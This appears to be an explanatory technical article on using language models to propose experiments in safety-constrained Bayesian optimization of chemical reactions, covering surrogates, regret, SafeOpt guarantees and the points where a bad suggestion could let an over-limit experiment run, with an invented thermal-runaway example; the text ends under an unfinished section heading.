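# Language models as candidate generators in constrained Bayesian optimization for chemistry

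## Bayesian optimization of reactions and the limits set on it

Bayesian optimization finds good experimental conditions in few trials. A chemist specifies which conditions may vary, such as temperature, concentration and solvent, and which result measures success, usually the yield of the product. Software then uses a statistical model of the results so far to choose each next experiment. The method suits laboratories because experiments are slow and expensive. Yu, Tutunov and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient and Principled Scientific Discovery through Bayesian Optimization*, write that a typical materials problem has 5 to 15 variables, and that each trial can take days to weeks and cost hundreds to thousands of dollars.

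Since about 2023, researchers have added large language models to Bayesian optimization. These programs, trained on very large amounts of text, can suggest conditions from a written description of a reaction. The optimizer usually makes the final choice. The suggestions can still be bad, and a bad one may be dangerous as well as waste time. For example, hot, concentrated conditions can give a good yield in a vessel that will overheat as soon as its cooling stops. Whether bad suggestions can lead to experiments outside a laboratory's limits depends largely on where in the procedure they enter.

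### The loop

In an invented example, a chemist runs a reaction in a stirred vessel whose jacket heats and cools it. The chemist controls the jacket temperature T, from 20 to 80 °C, and the reagent concentration c, from 0.5 to 2.0 mol/L, and wants the highest yield. (All the numbers for this reaction, here and below, are made up.) The two ranges form a rectangular search space, the declared set of conditions from which the optimizer may choose. Real search spaces have more dimensions. The simulated flow reactions in *Agentic Bayesian Optimization through Surrogate-Augmented Autoresearch* (2026), for example, have six: temperature from 0 to 150 °C, pressure from 1 to 10 bar, catalyst loading, residence time, pH and the share of water in the solvent.

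The chemist begins with a few experiments, chosen at random, spread evenly over the search space, or picked from experience. Software fits a surrogate to the results, which is a statistical model that predicts the outcome of an untried experiment and estimates the uncertainty. An acquisition function then combines the prediction and uncertainty into a single score for each candidate. A chemist or a robot runs the candidate with the highest score and measures the yield. The software refits the surrogate with the new result, and the cycle repeats until the budget runs out or the yield stops improving.

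Bayesian optimization can find good reaction conditions in few experiments and without a language model. In *Combining Bayesian optimization and automation to simultaneously optimize reaction conditions and routes*, Schilter, Pacheco Gutierrez and colleagues (2024) worked on four starting materials and two reaction routes at once. They reached more than 80% conversion for all four materials in 23 experiments, about 0.2% of the possible combinations. *Highly parallel optimisation of chemical reactions through automation and machine intelligence* describes Minerva, one of the platforms that choose a whole batch of experiments per cycle. Its developers tried it, also without a language model, on a nickel-catalysed coupling in a 96-well plate and then on the syntheses of two drug ingredients. For both ingredients it found several sets of conditions with yield and selectivity above 95%, measured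 by chromatogram peak area.

### Prediction, uncertainty and score

The usual surrogate is a Gaussian process. *Large language models as uncertainty-calibrated optimizers for experimental discovery* (2025) attributes this to the flexibility of Gaussian processes and their ability to quantify uncertainty even when data are few, as is normal in a chemistry campaign. A Gaussian process is a probability distribution over functions, under which the values at any finite set of conditions follow a joint normal distribution. It is defined mainly by its kernel, a function k that sets how similar the results at two sets of conditions are expected to be. With the common kernels for numerical variables, the expected similarity decreases as the conditions get farther apart.

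For an untried candidate x, the prediction μ(x) and its variance s²(x) are

μ(x) = m(x) + kₓᵀ (K + σ²I)⁻¹ (y − m)

s²(x) = k(x, x) − kₓᵀ (K + σ²I)⁻¹ kₓ

Here m(x) is the prediction before any data, y holds the measured results, and m holds the prior predictions for those same experiments. The vector kₓ lists the kernel values between x and each past experiment, K holds the kernel values among the past experiments, σ² is the variance of the measurement noise, and I is the identity matrix. The mean is the prior prediction plus a weighted sum of the differences between the measured results and their prior predictions, usually with the largest weights on experiments run under conditions similar to x. The variance is the prior variance minus the reduction due to past experiments. Once the kernel and noise level are fixed, the variance depends on which conditions were tested but not on the measured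 results.

Suppose the predicted yield is initially 50% everywhere, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points, and the first experiment returns 70% with negligible noise. A nearby candidate whose yield has a correlation of 0.8 with that result now has a predicted yield of 66% and a standard deviation of 12 points. A distant candidate with a correlation of 0.1 has a predicted yield of 52% and a standard deviation still close to 20 points. These updated values guide the choice of the next experiment.

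One widely used acquisition function, the upper confidence bound, adds a multiple of the standard deviation to the mean:

UCB(x) = μ(x) + κ s(x)

With κ = 1, the nearby candidate scores 78 and the distant one about 72, so the optimizer stays close to its one good result. With κ = 2, the scores are 90 and about 92, so it chooses the distant candidate. Yu and colleagues, who write κ as √β, note that users often tune it by hand.

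This score rewards high predicted yield and high uncertainty, and untried conditions are uncertain by construction. It has no term for heat, pressure or toxicity. The basic algorithm of Yu and colleagues searches the whole declared space for the highest score, with no other limit. In their tutorial, they tell scientists to write down safety regulations and other constraints at the outset, but leave out constrained Bayesian optimization as a more advanced topic.

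### Regret

Researchers judge optimizers by regret, which is how far each experiment's result falls short of the best possible one. If the best attainable yield is 90%, runs at 60%, 75% and 88% have regrets of 30, 15 and 2 points, and a cumulative regret of 47. Under smoothness conditions and with a suitable schedule for κ, the upper confidence bound with a Gaussian process has a proven guarantee that, with high probability, cumulative regret grows more slowly than the number of experiments, so the average regret per experiment falls towards zero.

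That guarantee concerns only wasted effort. A run at 88% yield has a regret of 2 points whether the flask stays cool or overheats and bursts. Minimizing regret can even favour more dangerous conditions. If yield in the invented reaction rises with both temperature and concentration, the best point of the rectangle is its hot, concentrated corner, 80 °C and 2.0 mol/L, and an optimizer lowers its regret by moving towards that corner. Regret avoids favouring experiments outside the laboratory's limits only if "the best possible experiment" means the best one the laboratory would permit.

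### The safety envelope

Which experiments the laboratory permits depends on the search space, on declared constraints and on learned constraints. Together these make up the safety envelope.

The search space consists of ranges and lists, so software can check each variable separately, but these checks miss limits that depend on a combination of variables. Hickman, Aldeghi and colleagues (2022), in *Bayesian optimization with known experimental and design constraints for chemistry applications*, observed that most optimization tools of the time treated every combination of the listed values as accessible. In their example, a chemist may want to explore 10 to 100 °C in water but only 10 to 66 °C in tetrahydrofuran, which has a lower boiling point. A tool that accepts only one temperature range will apply 10 to 100 °C to both solvents.

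A declared constraint is a rule, written down before the campaign, that excludes some combinations inside the search space. For example, it might forbid tetrahydrofuran above 66 °C, a total volume larger than the flask, or a pairing of two reagents that react violently. The software can check such a rule without running an experiment. Hickman and colleagues distinguish hard constraints, which admit no exceptions, from soft ones, which steer the optimizer away from a region without excluding it. Only hard constraints belong in a safety envelope, because a high enough score elsewhere in the scoring formula can outweigh a soft one.

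A learned constraint is a limit on a measured quantity, such as peak temperature, where the laboratory has to estimate from experiments how that quantity depends on the reaction conditions. Yu and colleagues make the general point that a constraint may depend on the same unknown mechanism as the objective, so nobody can say in advance whether a given experiment is acceptable. The experiments used to learn the constraint can themselves go too far over the limit, which is what the constraint is meant to prevent. Specialised methods for this problem include SafeOpt, which chooses only conditions that current evidence supports as safe, and acquisition functions with constraints built in.

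### A hazard that the ranges miss

Suppose the invented reaction releases 150 kJ of heat per mole of reagent, and one litre of the mixture absorbs 1.8 kJ for each kelvin of warming. In normal operation the jacket carries the heat away. If cooling fails and all the reagent then reacts, the mixture warms by 150c/1.8, or 83.3c kelvin, and its peak temperature is about

T + 83.3c

in degrees Celsius. The laboratory sets a limit of 180 °C on this peak.

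Process-safety engineers make the same calculation. Salim and Sharratt (2019), in *Chemical Reaction Safety Workshop*, divide the energy of the reaction by the heat capacity to get the adiabatic temperature rise, which is how much a mixture warms if it exchanges no heat with its surroundings. Multiplying this rise by the fraction of reagent that has not yet reacted, and adding the process temperature, gives the highest temperature that the intended reaction can produce after a cooling failure. The invented example sets the fraction to one, the worst case. If a chemist adds the reagent slowly and it reacts as it arrives, the fraction and the peak temperature are both lower.

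The result is an estimate with errors in both directions. As Techniques de l'Ingénieur's *Glossary* notes, the adiabatic assumption neglects heat losses, which makes the estimate too high, especially for small vessels. The example also uses the jacket temperature as the mixture temperature, which makes the estimate too low, because a mixture that is giving off heat is somewhat hotter than its jacket. The formula covers only the intended reaction, and Salim and Sharratt warn that the peak temperature may start a decomposition that releases further heat. A limit like 180 °C is typically set to keep the mixture below the temperature at which such a decomposition starts.

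An explosion at T2 Laboratories in Florida in December 2007 followed that course. Prach and Zhao recount in *Review on hazard classification methodology* that cooling failed to start on a 2,450-gallon reactor at 1:23 p.m., when the process was at about 180 °C. In less than ten minutes, the contents were hot enough for the sodium in the mixture to react with the solvent. The reactor exploded at 1:33, killing four people. A screening flask holds far less energy, but chemists look for good conditions partly so they can use them later at scale.

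Now let a language model propose two experiments.

Suggestion A is 60 °C and 1.5 mol/L. Both values are well within their ranges, but the temperature after a cooling failure would peak at 60 + 125 = 185 °C, five degrees over the limit.

Suggestion B is 90 °C and 1.0 mol/L. It is 10 °C above the temperature range, but its peak temperature is only 90 + 83 = 173 °C.

A check on ranges passes A and stops B, while a check on heat stops A and passes B, so ranges alone do not describe the hazard. The line T + 83.3c = 180 runs diagonally through the rectangle, with about 29% of the area beyond it. At 80 °C the highest acceptable concentration is 1.2 mol/L. At 2.0 mol/L no temperature in the range is acceptable, since even 20 °C leads to a peak of 187 °C. The corner with the highest yield, 80 °C and 2.0 mol/L, leads to a peak of 247 °C. The chemist could shrink the rectangle until every point in it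 passes, for instance by capping the concentration at 1.2 mol/L, but that would also exclude acceptable experiments such as 40 °C and 1.6 mol/L, which has a peak of 173 °C.

Suggestion B meets the heat limit but is still outside the envelope. The 80 °C ceiling may exist for a reason the heat formula leaves out, such as a solvent that boils at 85 °C. B's margin is also thin, since its peak would reach the limit if the true reaction heat were 8% higher, at 162 kJ/mol.

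If a chemist has already measured the reaction heat in a calorimeter, the laboratory can write the heat limit as a declared constraint, T + 83.3c ≤ 180, ideally with a margin, and a computer can check it immediately. If the reaction heat is unknown, the limit is a learned constraint, and the optimizer has to estimate the peak temperature from experiments and allow for the uncertainty in that estimate.

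### Why chemists want a language model in the loop

The main argument for adding a language model concerns the early experiments. *Accelerated Chemical Reaction Optimization Using Multi-Task Learning* points out that earlier self-optimizing reactors began with no information about the reaction and used their first runs to find out where good conditions might be. Those runs are a large share of a campaign limited to twenty or thirty experiments.

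A generic surrogate also lacks most of the knowledge a chemist gains from reading. Its kernel measures how close two settings are as numbers or labels, but does not encode chemical facts, such as which bases destroy a given reactant. Han, Ai and colleagues (2025) argue in *ChemBOMAS* that purely statistical optimization therefore often runs experiments in regions a chemist would consider implausible. Much of the missing knowledge is in the prose of papers, patents and handbooks, which a language model can take as input, unlike a Gaussian process.

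So far, there is clearer evidence that language models help an optimizer start well than that they improve its final result. In the simulated flow reactions of *Agentic Bayesian Optimization through Surrogate-Augmented Autoresearch*, a conventional optimizer reached a near-optimal yield slowly because it had to find the productive region from scratch. LLAMBO, which relies on a language model throughout, started well from the written description but levelled off far below the optimum. The researchers modelled the yield formulas on well-known named reactions, so textbook knowledge may help more in this test than it would with an unfamiliar reaction. *Reproducibility Study of Large Language Model Bayesian Optimization* (2025) found a similar early advantage outside chemistry, in tuning the settings of machine-learning programs. Warm starts are first experiments based on suggestions or earlier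 knowledge. Those that a language model proposed from a description of the problem gave lower regret than random or evenly spaced designs, and the fullest description worked best. The evenly stratified design still covered the search space with more varied points.

Laboratory results are harder to credit to the language model. In *Large language models transform organic synthesis from reaction prediction to automation*, Kumar, Kumar and Lagun (2026) report on Chemma, a language model fine-tuned on 1.28 million questions and answers about reactions. In a campaign that combined human and machine choices, Chemma helped find a ligand and a solvent for a previously unreported coupling within 15 experiments, with an isolated yield of 67%. They caution that when an optimizer, instruments and people all contribute, the performance belongs to the whole system unless someone has tested the parts separately.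 Similarly, if a hybrid system has never run a dangerous experiment, the reason may be a rule in the software, a careful chemist or luck.

### Where a suggestion can enter, and what counts as a leak

Surveys sort the hybrid methods by how they use the language model. *Unleashing LLMs in Bayesian Optimization* (2026) mentions using it for starting points, candidate experiments and prior beliefs. Han and colleagues add surrogate modelling, designing acquisition functions and analysing the search space, and their own system also generates artificial data. The useful safety question is whether each use can produce a leak.

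A leak occurs when a language model's output either lets an experiment outside the safety envelope go ahead or changes the envelope. If the laboratory has declared the heat limit, running suggestion A because a language model proposed it is a leak. Running B for the same reason is also a leak, although B would have stayed below 180 °C. So is an edit from the model that raises the temperature ceiling from 80 to 95 °C, even if no experiment uses the extra range. A suggestion of 25 °C and 0.5 mol/L, where the reaction hardly proceeds, wastes a run and adds regret but is not a leak. If the laboratory declared only the two ranges, running A is not a leak either, because the envelope left out the hazard and an optimizer without a language model could have picked the same point.

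| Entry point | What the language model supplies | How a bad output could become a leak |
|---|---|---|
| First experiments | Conditions to run before the surrogate has data | The runs bypass the acquisition step, and with it any check that exists only there |
| Predictions | A shift in the surrogate's predicted results | The shift reaches the estimate of a learned constraint as well as the estimate of yield |
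| Training data | Artificial results for untried conditions | Artificial values count as evidence that a learned constraint is met |
| Narrowing of the space | Regions in which to search | The new region includes conditions that the old envelope excluded |
| Candidate points | Complete sets of conditions | The software runs a candidate without testing it against ranges and constraints |
| Problem definition | Ranges, constraints or the objective | The edit takes effect without approval and moves the envelope |

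The row on training data is the least obvious. The variance formula does not include measured values, so an invented result placed near a candidate lowers the uncertainty there exactly as much as a real one would, provided the software assigns both the same noise. If the laboratory estimates peak temperature from a mixture of measured and invented values, hot conditions can look well understood before anyone has tried them. If the invented values concern only yield and a separate declared rule sets the heat limit, the same false confidence only wastes experiments.

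## How an optimizer keeps to its limits: declared constraints and SafeOpt

Declared constraints are easier to enforce, because software can check them in advance. Hickman and colleagues added these constraints to Gryffin, their optimizer for chemistry. The chemist writes a short Python function that takes a set of conditions and returns whether the laboratory permits them. For the invented reaction, the function would compute T + 83.3c and reject anything above 180.

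### Rules inside the search for the next experiment

Gryffin applies the function while searching for the candidate with the best acquisition score. It first draws random points from the whole search space and discards those that fail. It then improves each remaining point in small steps, stopping when the next step would break the rule. For choices from a list, such as the solvent, it makes a change only if the new combination passes. Gryffin can also search with a genetic algorithm, which recombines and mutates good candidates. If a new candidate breaks the rule, the software moves it back to the edge of the permitted region. With either search, Gryffin proposes only conditions that satisfy the rule.

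This approach takes extra computing. About 71% of the rectangle in the invented example meets the heat limit, so Gryffin would need about 1.4 random draws for each usable point. The number of draws grows as the permitted region shrinks, and Hickman and colleagues advise against regions smaller than about 1% of the search space. Their version also cannot handle equality constraints on continuous variables, such as two volumes that must add up to a fixed total, so the chemist has to remove one variable and calculate it from the other.

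One test of Gryffin used a simulated synthesis of fullerene derivatives in a flow reactor. Each of two pumps could deliver up to 200 microlitres per minute, but the total flow had to stay between 10 and 310, and neither flow could be more than twice the other. Flows of 200 and 150, for example, are each within the pump's range but exceed the limit on the total. Gryffin obeyed all the flow rules. On eight mathematical test surfaces with other constraints, every method in the comparison obeyed them, including plain random search. So a check against declared constraints works even when the proposals are bad. A language model that proposes nonsense will still waste computing time and experiments, but the check will prevent any forbidden experiment from being run.

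Industrial software covers more kinds of rule. Dürholt, Asche and colleagues (2024) describe *BoFire*, an open-source package that several companies, including Evonik and BASF, use for their own chemistry. Users can declare linear and nonlinear equations and inequalities, limit the number of ingredients in a mixture, or require all experiments in a batch to share a value. In the paper's example, a chemist designs a paint from 20 compounds, with at most five in any mixture, and tests each batch at a single temperature. Checking each experiment separately will not catch a violation of the temperature rule, because the rule applies across the batch. If someone replaces one paint in a finished batch with a language model's suggestion at a different temperature, every paint may be acceptable on its own, but the batch breaks the rule.

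### Experiments that never reach the check

These rules apply only to points that pass through the software's search. If the laboratory sends a language model's warm-start suggestions straight to a robot before switching on the optimizer, nothing checks them against the rules. Suggestion A (60 °C and 1.5 mol/L) would fail the heat rule because its peak temperature is 185 °C, but the robot would still run it, and the optimizer would later treat the result as ordinary data.

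According to its documentation, BoFire's design-of-experiments tools let users supply fixed experiments, which count as part of the plan but stay unchanged during the optimization. This is useful for a standard run that the laboratory wants in every batch. But the solver cannot repair a fixed experiment that violates a constraint, so a separate check has to catch it.

The obvious remedy is to check every rule again at the last step before the equipment, no matter where the experiment came from. BoFire would make this fairly easy because it stores the problem definition, including the constraints, separately from the optimization code. Dürholt and colleagues point out that a laboratory can install the definitions alone, for instance in the software layer between the planner and the equipment. That layer could then apply the same rules to experiments that BoFire did not choose.

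### Trading yield against the risk of a violation

When the heat limit is a learned constraint, the laboratory can collect the data for it with the cooling on. A calorimeter can measure the heat that each run gives off, and software can use that measurement to calculate the peak temperature that a cooling failure would cause. A separate surrogate then predicts this peak for untried conditions. In this example, a run violates the constraint if a cooling failure under its conditions would take the mixture past 180 °C.

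One way to use such a prediction is constrained expected improvement. Expected improvement is an acquisition function that scores a candidate by how much its result would beat the best one so far, on average, with any worse result counted as zero. The constrained version multiplies this by the probability that the candidate meets the limit:

score(x) = EI(x) × P(peak(x) ≤ 180 °C)

The method goes back at least to *Bayesian Optimization with Unknown Constraints* (Gelbart, Snoek and Adams, 2014), which covers problems where the experimenter can measure the objective and the constraint separately.

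Suppose that, after several runs, the surrogate predicts a peak of 172 °C for suggestion A with a standard deviation of 8 °C. The limit is one standard deviation above the prediction, so the probability of meeting it is 0.84. If A's expected improvement is 10 percentage points of yield, its score is 0.84 × 10 = 8.4. A cooler candidate with an expected improvement of 6 points and a 99% chance of meeting the limit scores 5.9. The optimizer runs A, despite an estimated 16% chance of a violation. A large enough expected improvement can outweigh any risk short of certain violation. Even a candidate with a 50% chance of meeting the limit would beat the cooler one if its expected improvement were 12 points.

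This approach is reasonable when a violation only wastes time. In *Anubis*, Hickman, Tom and colleagues (2025) studied experiments that fail, such as a synthesis that gives no product or a material too unstable to measure. Their software learns from pass or fail results alone. They assume that violations are "inconvenient rather than catastrophic", and treat safe optimization, where no run may break the limit, as a different problem.

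*Anubis* compares several ways to use the probability of success. One is the product above, except that by default the software caps the probability at 0.5 before multiplying. The cap keeps the search from staying where success is nearly certain, but it also means that A, at 0.84, gets no penalty compared with a candidate that is sure to pass. Another method considers only candidates whose probability exceeds a threshold. The tests used thresholds of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8, and A would pass all three.

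The higher thresholds reduced failures. On four continuous test surfaces, between 28% and 56% of randomly chosen experiments failed. With the threshold at 0.8, failures ranged from 7% to 16%, but at 0.2 they ranged from 9% to 84%. In a search for stable perovskites, where few candidates are stable, about 75% of trials failed with the threshold at 0.5, compared with 90% for random choice. This reduction helps a chemist who wants to avoid pointless syntheses, but such failure rates would be unacceptable if each failure meant a vessel that could overheat.

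Pass or fail results also give little warning that a limit is close. A measured peak of 175 °C would show this, but a "pass" under the same conditions looks the same as a pass at 80 °C. An optimizer that learns a limit from measured values can be cautious before the first violation.

### SafeOpt, step by step

SafeOpt (Sui et al., 2015) uses that warning by running only conditions whose pessimistic estimate still meets the limit. The original version defined safety as a minimum value of the objective itself. Berkenkamp, Krause and Schoellig (2016), in *Bayesian Optimization with Safety Constraints*, extended it to limits on other quantities while tuning a drone's flight controller. Chemistry needs their version because yield and peak temperature are separate measurements.

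SafeOpt cannot find its first safe point, so the chemist has to supply at least one set of conditions already known to meet every limit. These conditions form the initial safe set. In the invented example, they could be 40 °C and 1.0 mol/L, with a peak temperature of 123 °C.

The optimizer then computes confidence bounds for the peak at every candidate: the predicted value plus and minus a multiple of the standard deviation. For an upper limit, the pessimistic bound is the higher one. Berkenkamp and colleagues used a multiplier of 2 in their drone experiments, and *BOATS* (2024), which applies SafeOpt to the control of thermoacoustic oscillations, has the same rule in the form needed here. A candidate is in the safe set if

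μ(x) + 2s(x) ≤ 180 °C

where μ and s now refer to the peak temperature. For suggestion A the bound is 172 + 16 = 188 °C, so SafeOpt does not run it. As A's true peak is 185 °C, the exclusion is correct.

The safe set grows as measurements arrive. Suppose the surrogate starts with a predicted peak of 150 °C everywhere and a standard deviation of 30 °C. The pessimistic bound is then 210 °C throughout the rectangle, so only the chemist's starting point qualifies. The first run there peaks at 123 °C, measured with negligible noise. For a neighbouring candidate whose peak has a correlation of 0.9 with this result, the prediction falls to 126 °C and the standard deviation to 13 °C. Its bound is now 152 °C, so it joins the safe set. A more distant candidate, with a correlation of 0.6, still has a bound of 182 °C and can join only after a closer measurement lowers it.

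SafeOpt chooses the next experiment from two groups within the safe set. Potential maximizers are conditions that might still give the best yield. Expanders are conditions where a favourable result would bring new candidates into the safe set. SafeOpt runs the candidate with the widest confidence interval for any measured quantity, refits its surrogates and repeats the process. Early runs therefore tend to lie at the edge of the safe set, while later ones alternate between expanding the set and refining the best conditions.

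A multiplier of 2 requires about a 97.7% probability of meeting the limit, if the surrogate is right. The strictest threshold in *Anubis*, 0.8, corresponds to a multiplier of only 0.84. The two approaches differ in degree on this point, but SafeOpt also has a known safe start and a theorem about the bounds.

This caution also excludes acceptable experiments. At 40 °C and 1.6 mol/L, for example, the true peak is 173 °C, but even with a perfectly accurate prediction, SafeOpt would not run the experiment until the standard deviation had fallen to about 3.3 °C. It may also miss good conditions. *BOATS* warns that the permitted conditions may form separate regions, and an optimizer that starts in one may never reach the others.

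### What the theorem promises and assumes

Berkenkamp and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, every experiment meets every constraint and, after a finite number of experiments, the recommended conditions are nearly as good as the best ones safely reachable from the starting set. The user chooses δ. With δ = 0.05, the chance of even one violation in the whole campaign is at most 5%.

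The multiplier needed for this promise is

B + 4σ√(γ + 1 + ln(1/δ))

Here σ describes the measurement noise, and γ is the most information that the measurements so far could have revealed about the unknown functions. B is an upper limit on the norm of those functions, which measures how large and irregular they are under the chosen kernel. The norm is defined in a reproducing kernel Hilbert space, roughly the family of functions that can be built from the kernel.

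The guarantee therefore depends on several assumptions. The starting conditions must meet the limits. The true relation between conditions and peak temperature must belong to the kernel's family and have a norm of at most B. The noise must satisfy a formal bound on how often it takes extreme values. The full theorem also requires a finite list of candidates and a known bound on how steeply the functions can change. Without the bound on steepness, Berkenkamp and colleagues still prove safety, but not that the optimizer explores everything it safely could.

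The theorem holds for any true function whose norm stays below B, even one that an adversary picks or that looks atypical under the surrogate's prior. But B is the hardest input for a chemist to supply. If a decomposition starts at some temperature and the heat release jumps, the norm may be far larger than smooth results at lower temperatures would suggest.

### The gap between the theorem and the software

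Fiedler, Menn and colleagues (2024), in *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization*, report that, to their knowledge, every implementation of SafeOpt and its variants had replaced the theoretical multiplier with a rule of thumb. The theoretical multiplier is often so large that the safe set hardly grows. The rules of thumb work better in practice, but the theorem does not cover them.

The multiplier of 2 is one of these. Berkenkamp and colleagues explain that a constant value roughly limits the chance of failure in each experiment, whereas the theorem covers the entire campaign. A run exactly at the edge of the safe set would have a 2.3% chance of a violation, so 30 such runs with independent errors would have about a 50% chance of at least one. The risk is lower in real campaigns because many runs lie well inside the edge and errors at similar conditions are correlated. Still, an optimizer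 maximizing yield will place many of its runs near the limit. *Boundary Exploration for Bayesian Optimization With Unknown Physical Constraints* found that the best solution was on the boundary of the permitted region in all the real-world benchmark problems it analysed. The same is true of the invented reaction, because yield rises towards the hot, concentrated corner.

The kernel's settings matter as much as the multiplier. Most users of Gaussian processes re-estimate these settings as data come in. Berkenkamp and colleagues fixed theirs before the first flight, because settings fitted to data that the optimizer has selected can produce intervals that miss the true function. *Safety-Aware Cascade Controller Tuning Using Constrained Bayesian Optimization* (2020) shows this effect in a motor controller. SafeOpt broke the limit five times with re-estimated settings and never with fixed ones,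 though it converged more slowly with fixed settings. With re-estimated settings, it broke the limit even more often than ordinary constrained optimization did, because SafeOpt samples near the edge of its estimated safe region. For the real machine, the engineers chose constrained optimization with extra safety measures.

Researchers have tried to remove the need for a known B. *PACSBO* (2024) estimates the norm from data and notes that too low a value may lead to unsafe experiments and too high a value to excessive caution. *Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces* (2025) deliberately overestimates the norm and proves that the resulting algorithm is safe. *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control* (2025) concludes that nobody can currently ensure that algorithms relying on a stated norm limit are safe in practice.

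Fiedler and colleagues propose basing safety on steepness instead. Their algorithm, LoSBO, requires a known limit on how fast the constrained quantity can change and a limit on the measurement error. This suits chemistry rather well, because a chemist can often reason about steepness from physics. Suppose the chemist is sure that the invented reaction releases no more than 200 kJ/mol. The peak then rises by at most 1 °C per degree of jacket temperature and 111 °C per mol/L. The measured peak was 123 °C at 40 °C and 1.0 mol/L. At 50 °C and 1.2 mol/L, it can be at most 123 + 10 + 22 = 155 °C, apart from measurement error, so that experiment is safe to run. The same calculation gives an upper limit of 199 °C for suggestion A, so the algorithm excludes it.

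A declared constraint based on the same worst case, T + 111c ≤ 180, would forbid 50 °C and 1.2 mol/L, since the sum is 183 °C. The measurement allows the optimizer to try conditions that this constraint would exclude. But if a decomposition can begin within the range, both the assumed steepness and the conclusion are wrong.

### What a language model may touch

If a language model changes only the predicted yield, for example by marking a region as promising, the safe set for any given set of measurements does not change, because its inequality contains only the peak temperature. Bad advice can still send the optimizer to poor conditions within that set and delay the discovery of better ones. The first half of the theorem still holds, but the second half, about finding nearly the best yield, may fail.

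This depends on separate surrogates for yield and peak temperature. Berkenkamp and colleagues also allow a joint model in which the two quantities are correlated, so yield data help to predict the constraint, and a false yield can change the predicted peak temperature. In the original SafeOpt, the objective and the constraint are the same function, so any change to the predicted objective also changes the safe set.

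The initial safe points need more care. A language model might propose suggestion A as a mild, well-precedented place to start. If the software enters A into the initial safe set, the optimizer can run it without any test, because the theorem assumes these points are safe. In the practical version by Berkenkamp and colleagues, the safe set at every step includes the whole initial set, whatever the measurements show. Even after a run of A peaked at 185 °C, A would still count as safe, and the optimizer could choose it again.

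The prior for the constraint is just as sensitive. Suppose a language model describes the reaction as only mildly exothermic, and the software lowers the initial prediction for the peak from 150 to 115 °C while keeping the standard deviation at 30. The pessimistic bound is then 175 °C everywhere before any experiment, so the whole rectangle counts as safe, including the corner at 80 °C and 2.0 mol/L, where the true peak is 247 °C. A first measurement of 123 °C at the starting point would hardly change the estimate for that corner. A language model that picks the kernel can cause the same error less visibly. If it chooses a kernel in which the peak varies more slowly with the conditions, raising a correlation from 0.6 to 0.9, the distant candidate's bound falls from 182 to 152 °C.

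Adding artificial peak temperatures to the training data or changing the 180 °C limit would also invalidate the theorem's guarantee. In each of these cases the algorithm may still stay safe, because the language model may be right. But the assumptions behind the 1 − δ are no longer established, and the software will report the same confidence as before. A laboratory can use chemical advice on hazards safely enough if the advice only removes points from the safe set or raises the predicted peak. With the single inequality above, those changes can only make the search more cautious.

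### Accepting a chosen rate of violations

Zhang, Park and Simeone (2023), in *Bayesian Optimization with Formal Safety Guarantees via Online Conformal Prediction*, allow some violations and in exchange need no assumption about the shape of the constraint function. The user chooses a tolerated violation rate α above zero. If the constraint measurements have no noise, the algorithm guarantees that the fraction of experiments over the limit is at most α. With noisy measurements, it guarantees this with probability at least 1 − δ.

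The method builds on online conformal prediction, which corrects a model's uncertainty intervals according to how they have performed so far. SafeOpt scales its intervals by a multiplier fixed by theory or habit. This method instead checks after each run whether the conditions met the limit, and adjusts the multiplier to keep the running total of violations within the tolerated rate. When measurements are noisy, it also adds a margin, because a run that appears to have passed may have failed.

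The chemist still has to know at least one safe set of conditions, because without one, no algorithm could meet the safety guarantee for every possible constraint function. The laboratory also has to measure the constrained quantity in every run and know a limit on how often noise produces large errors.

One advantage of this trade for language models is that a bad prior for peak temperature would no longer void the guarantee, which does not depend on the prior. A bad prior could still use up the allowance early. But a starting point wrongly claimed to be safe would break the method, as it breaks SafeOpt. Invented measurements would also break it, because the optimizer would be correcting itself against results that nobody had observed.

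Whether the trade suits a chemical hazard depends on how much harm a violation could do. With α = 0.1, a campaign of 30 experiments may include three violations. The guarantee covers only their number, so a peak of 181 °C counts the same as one of 247 °C. This scheme works well for a limit on impurity levels. For the heat limit, a laboratory would presumably want a second safeguard, such as a small vessel or an independent shutdown.

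### Evidence from reactors and other machines

*A Decade of Bayesian Optimization for Controller Tuning and Robot Learning* (2026) introduces safe optimization with a chemical example, a reactor whose temperature must never exceed a critical value. The applications it lists are drones, rotating drives, a pendulum and legged robots. Fiedler and colleagues add deep brain stimulation. Most of the evidence for the method on hardware thus comes from control engineering, where a trial can take seconds and a good simulation or an old controller often provides a safe starting point.

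In drone experiments, Berkenkamp and colleagues gave SafeOpt a range of controller settings that included some certain to crash the vehicle. None of the 30 trials with a simple controller fell below the safety threshold. With a more complex controller and explicit safety constraints, SafeOpt again ran only safe settings. Without the constraints, the same search eventually chose an unsafe one. The experiments used the multiplier of 2 and the fixed kernel settings, so they support the practical recipe more than the theorem.

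For reactors, *ECCBO* (2024) reports simulations of the Williams-Otto reactor, a standard test problem in process control. Earlier work on the same problem had found that ordinary constrained optimization often tried operating points far beyond the limits and stayed there until the next update, while safe optimization did not. *ECCBO* relies partly on feedback control to stay within the limits, with a controller adjusting the reactor temperature to hold a concentration at its set value. In the example, the optimizer moved to the limiting concentration, 0.12 kg per kg, without trying any set value beyond it. The norm limit B is supposed to cover surprises such as a decomposition reaction that the modellers left out, which can happen in a real reactor but not in a simulated one.

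### Regret guarantees and safety guarantees

An optimizer can meet a regret guarantee without meeting a safety guarantee, and vice versa. One that repeats the chemist's starting conditions 30 times stays within the limits, but its average regret never falls. Another might find the best yield in five runs, with very low regret, but exceed the heat limit in four of them.

The *Anubis* benchmarks show that a strategy with fewer failures can still rank worse on regret. On one test surface, the strategy with the fewest failures, at about 3% of experiments, recorded each failure as the worst result seen so far. Its average rank on regret was 6.1 among 11 strategies, where 1 is best. The strategy with the 0.8 threshold failed in about 8% of experiments but had an average rank of 3.5. Hickman and colleagues therefore report both failures and regret for every method.

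The guarantees also differ in how they account for early runs. Early mistakes matter less to average regret as later runs improve, but the safety half of the SafeOpt theorem covers every run from the first. A proof that an optimizer's average regret falls to zero despite a language model's bad advice therefore doesn't rule out ten early runs at 80 °C and 2.0 mol/L, all far over the heat limit.

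## LGBO: suggestions that shift the optimizer's predictions

Yuan, Chen and colleagues introduced LLM-Guided Bayesian Optimization, or LGBO, in *Unleashing LLMs in Bayesian Optimization*. Before every experiment, a language model suggests either one set of conditions or a rectangular region, such as 50 to 70 °C and 0.8 to 1.2 mol/L, and gives a confidence between 0 and 1. The software raises the predicted yield for those conditions, and the acquisition function then picks the experiment as usual. Yuan and colleagues prefer regions because they think language models are better at rough guidance, such as "high temperature and low pressure", than at precise comparisons.

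### From a region to a shift in predicted yield

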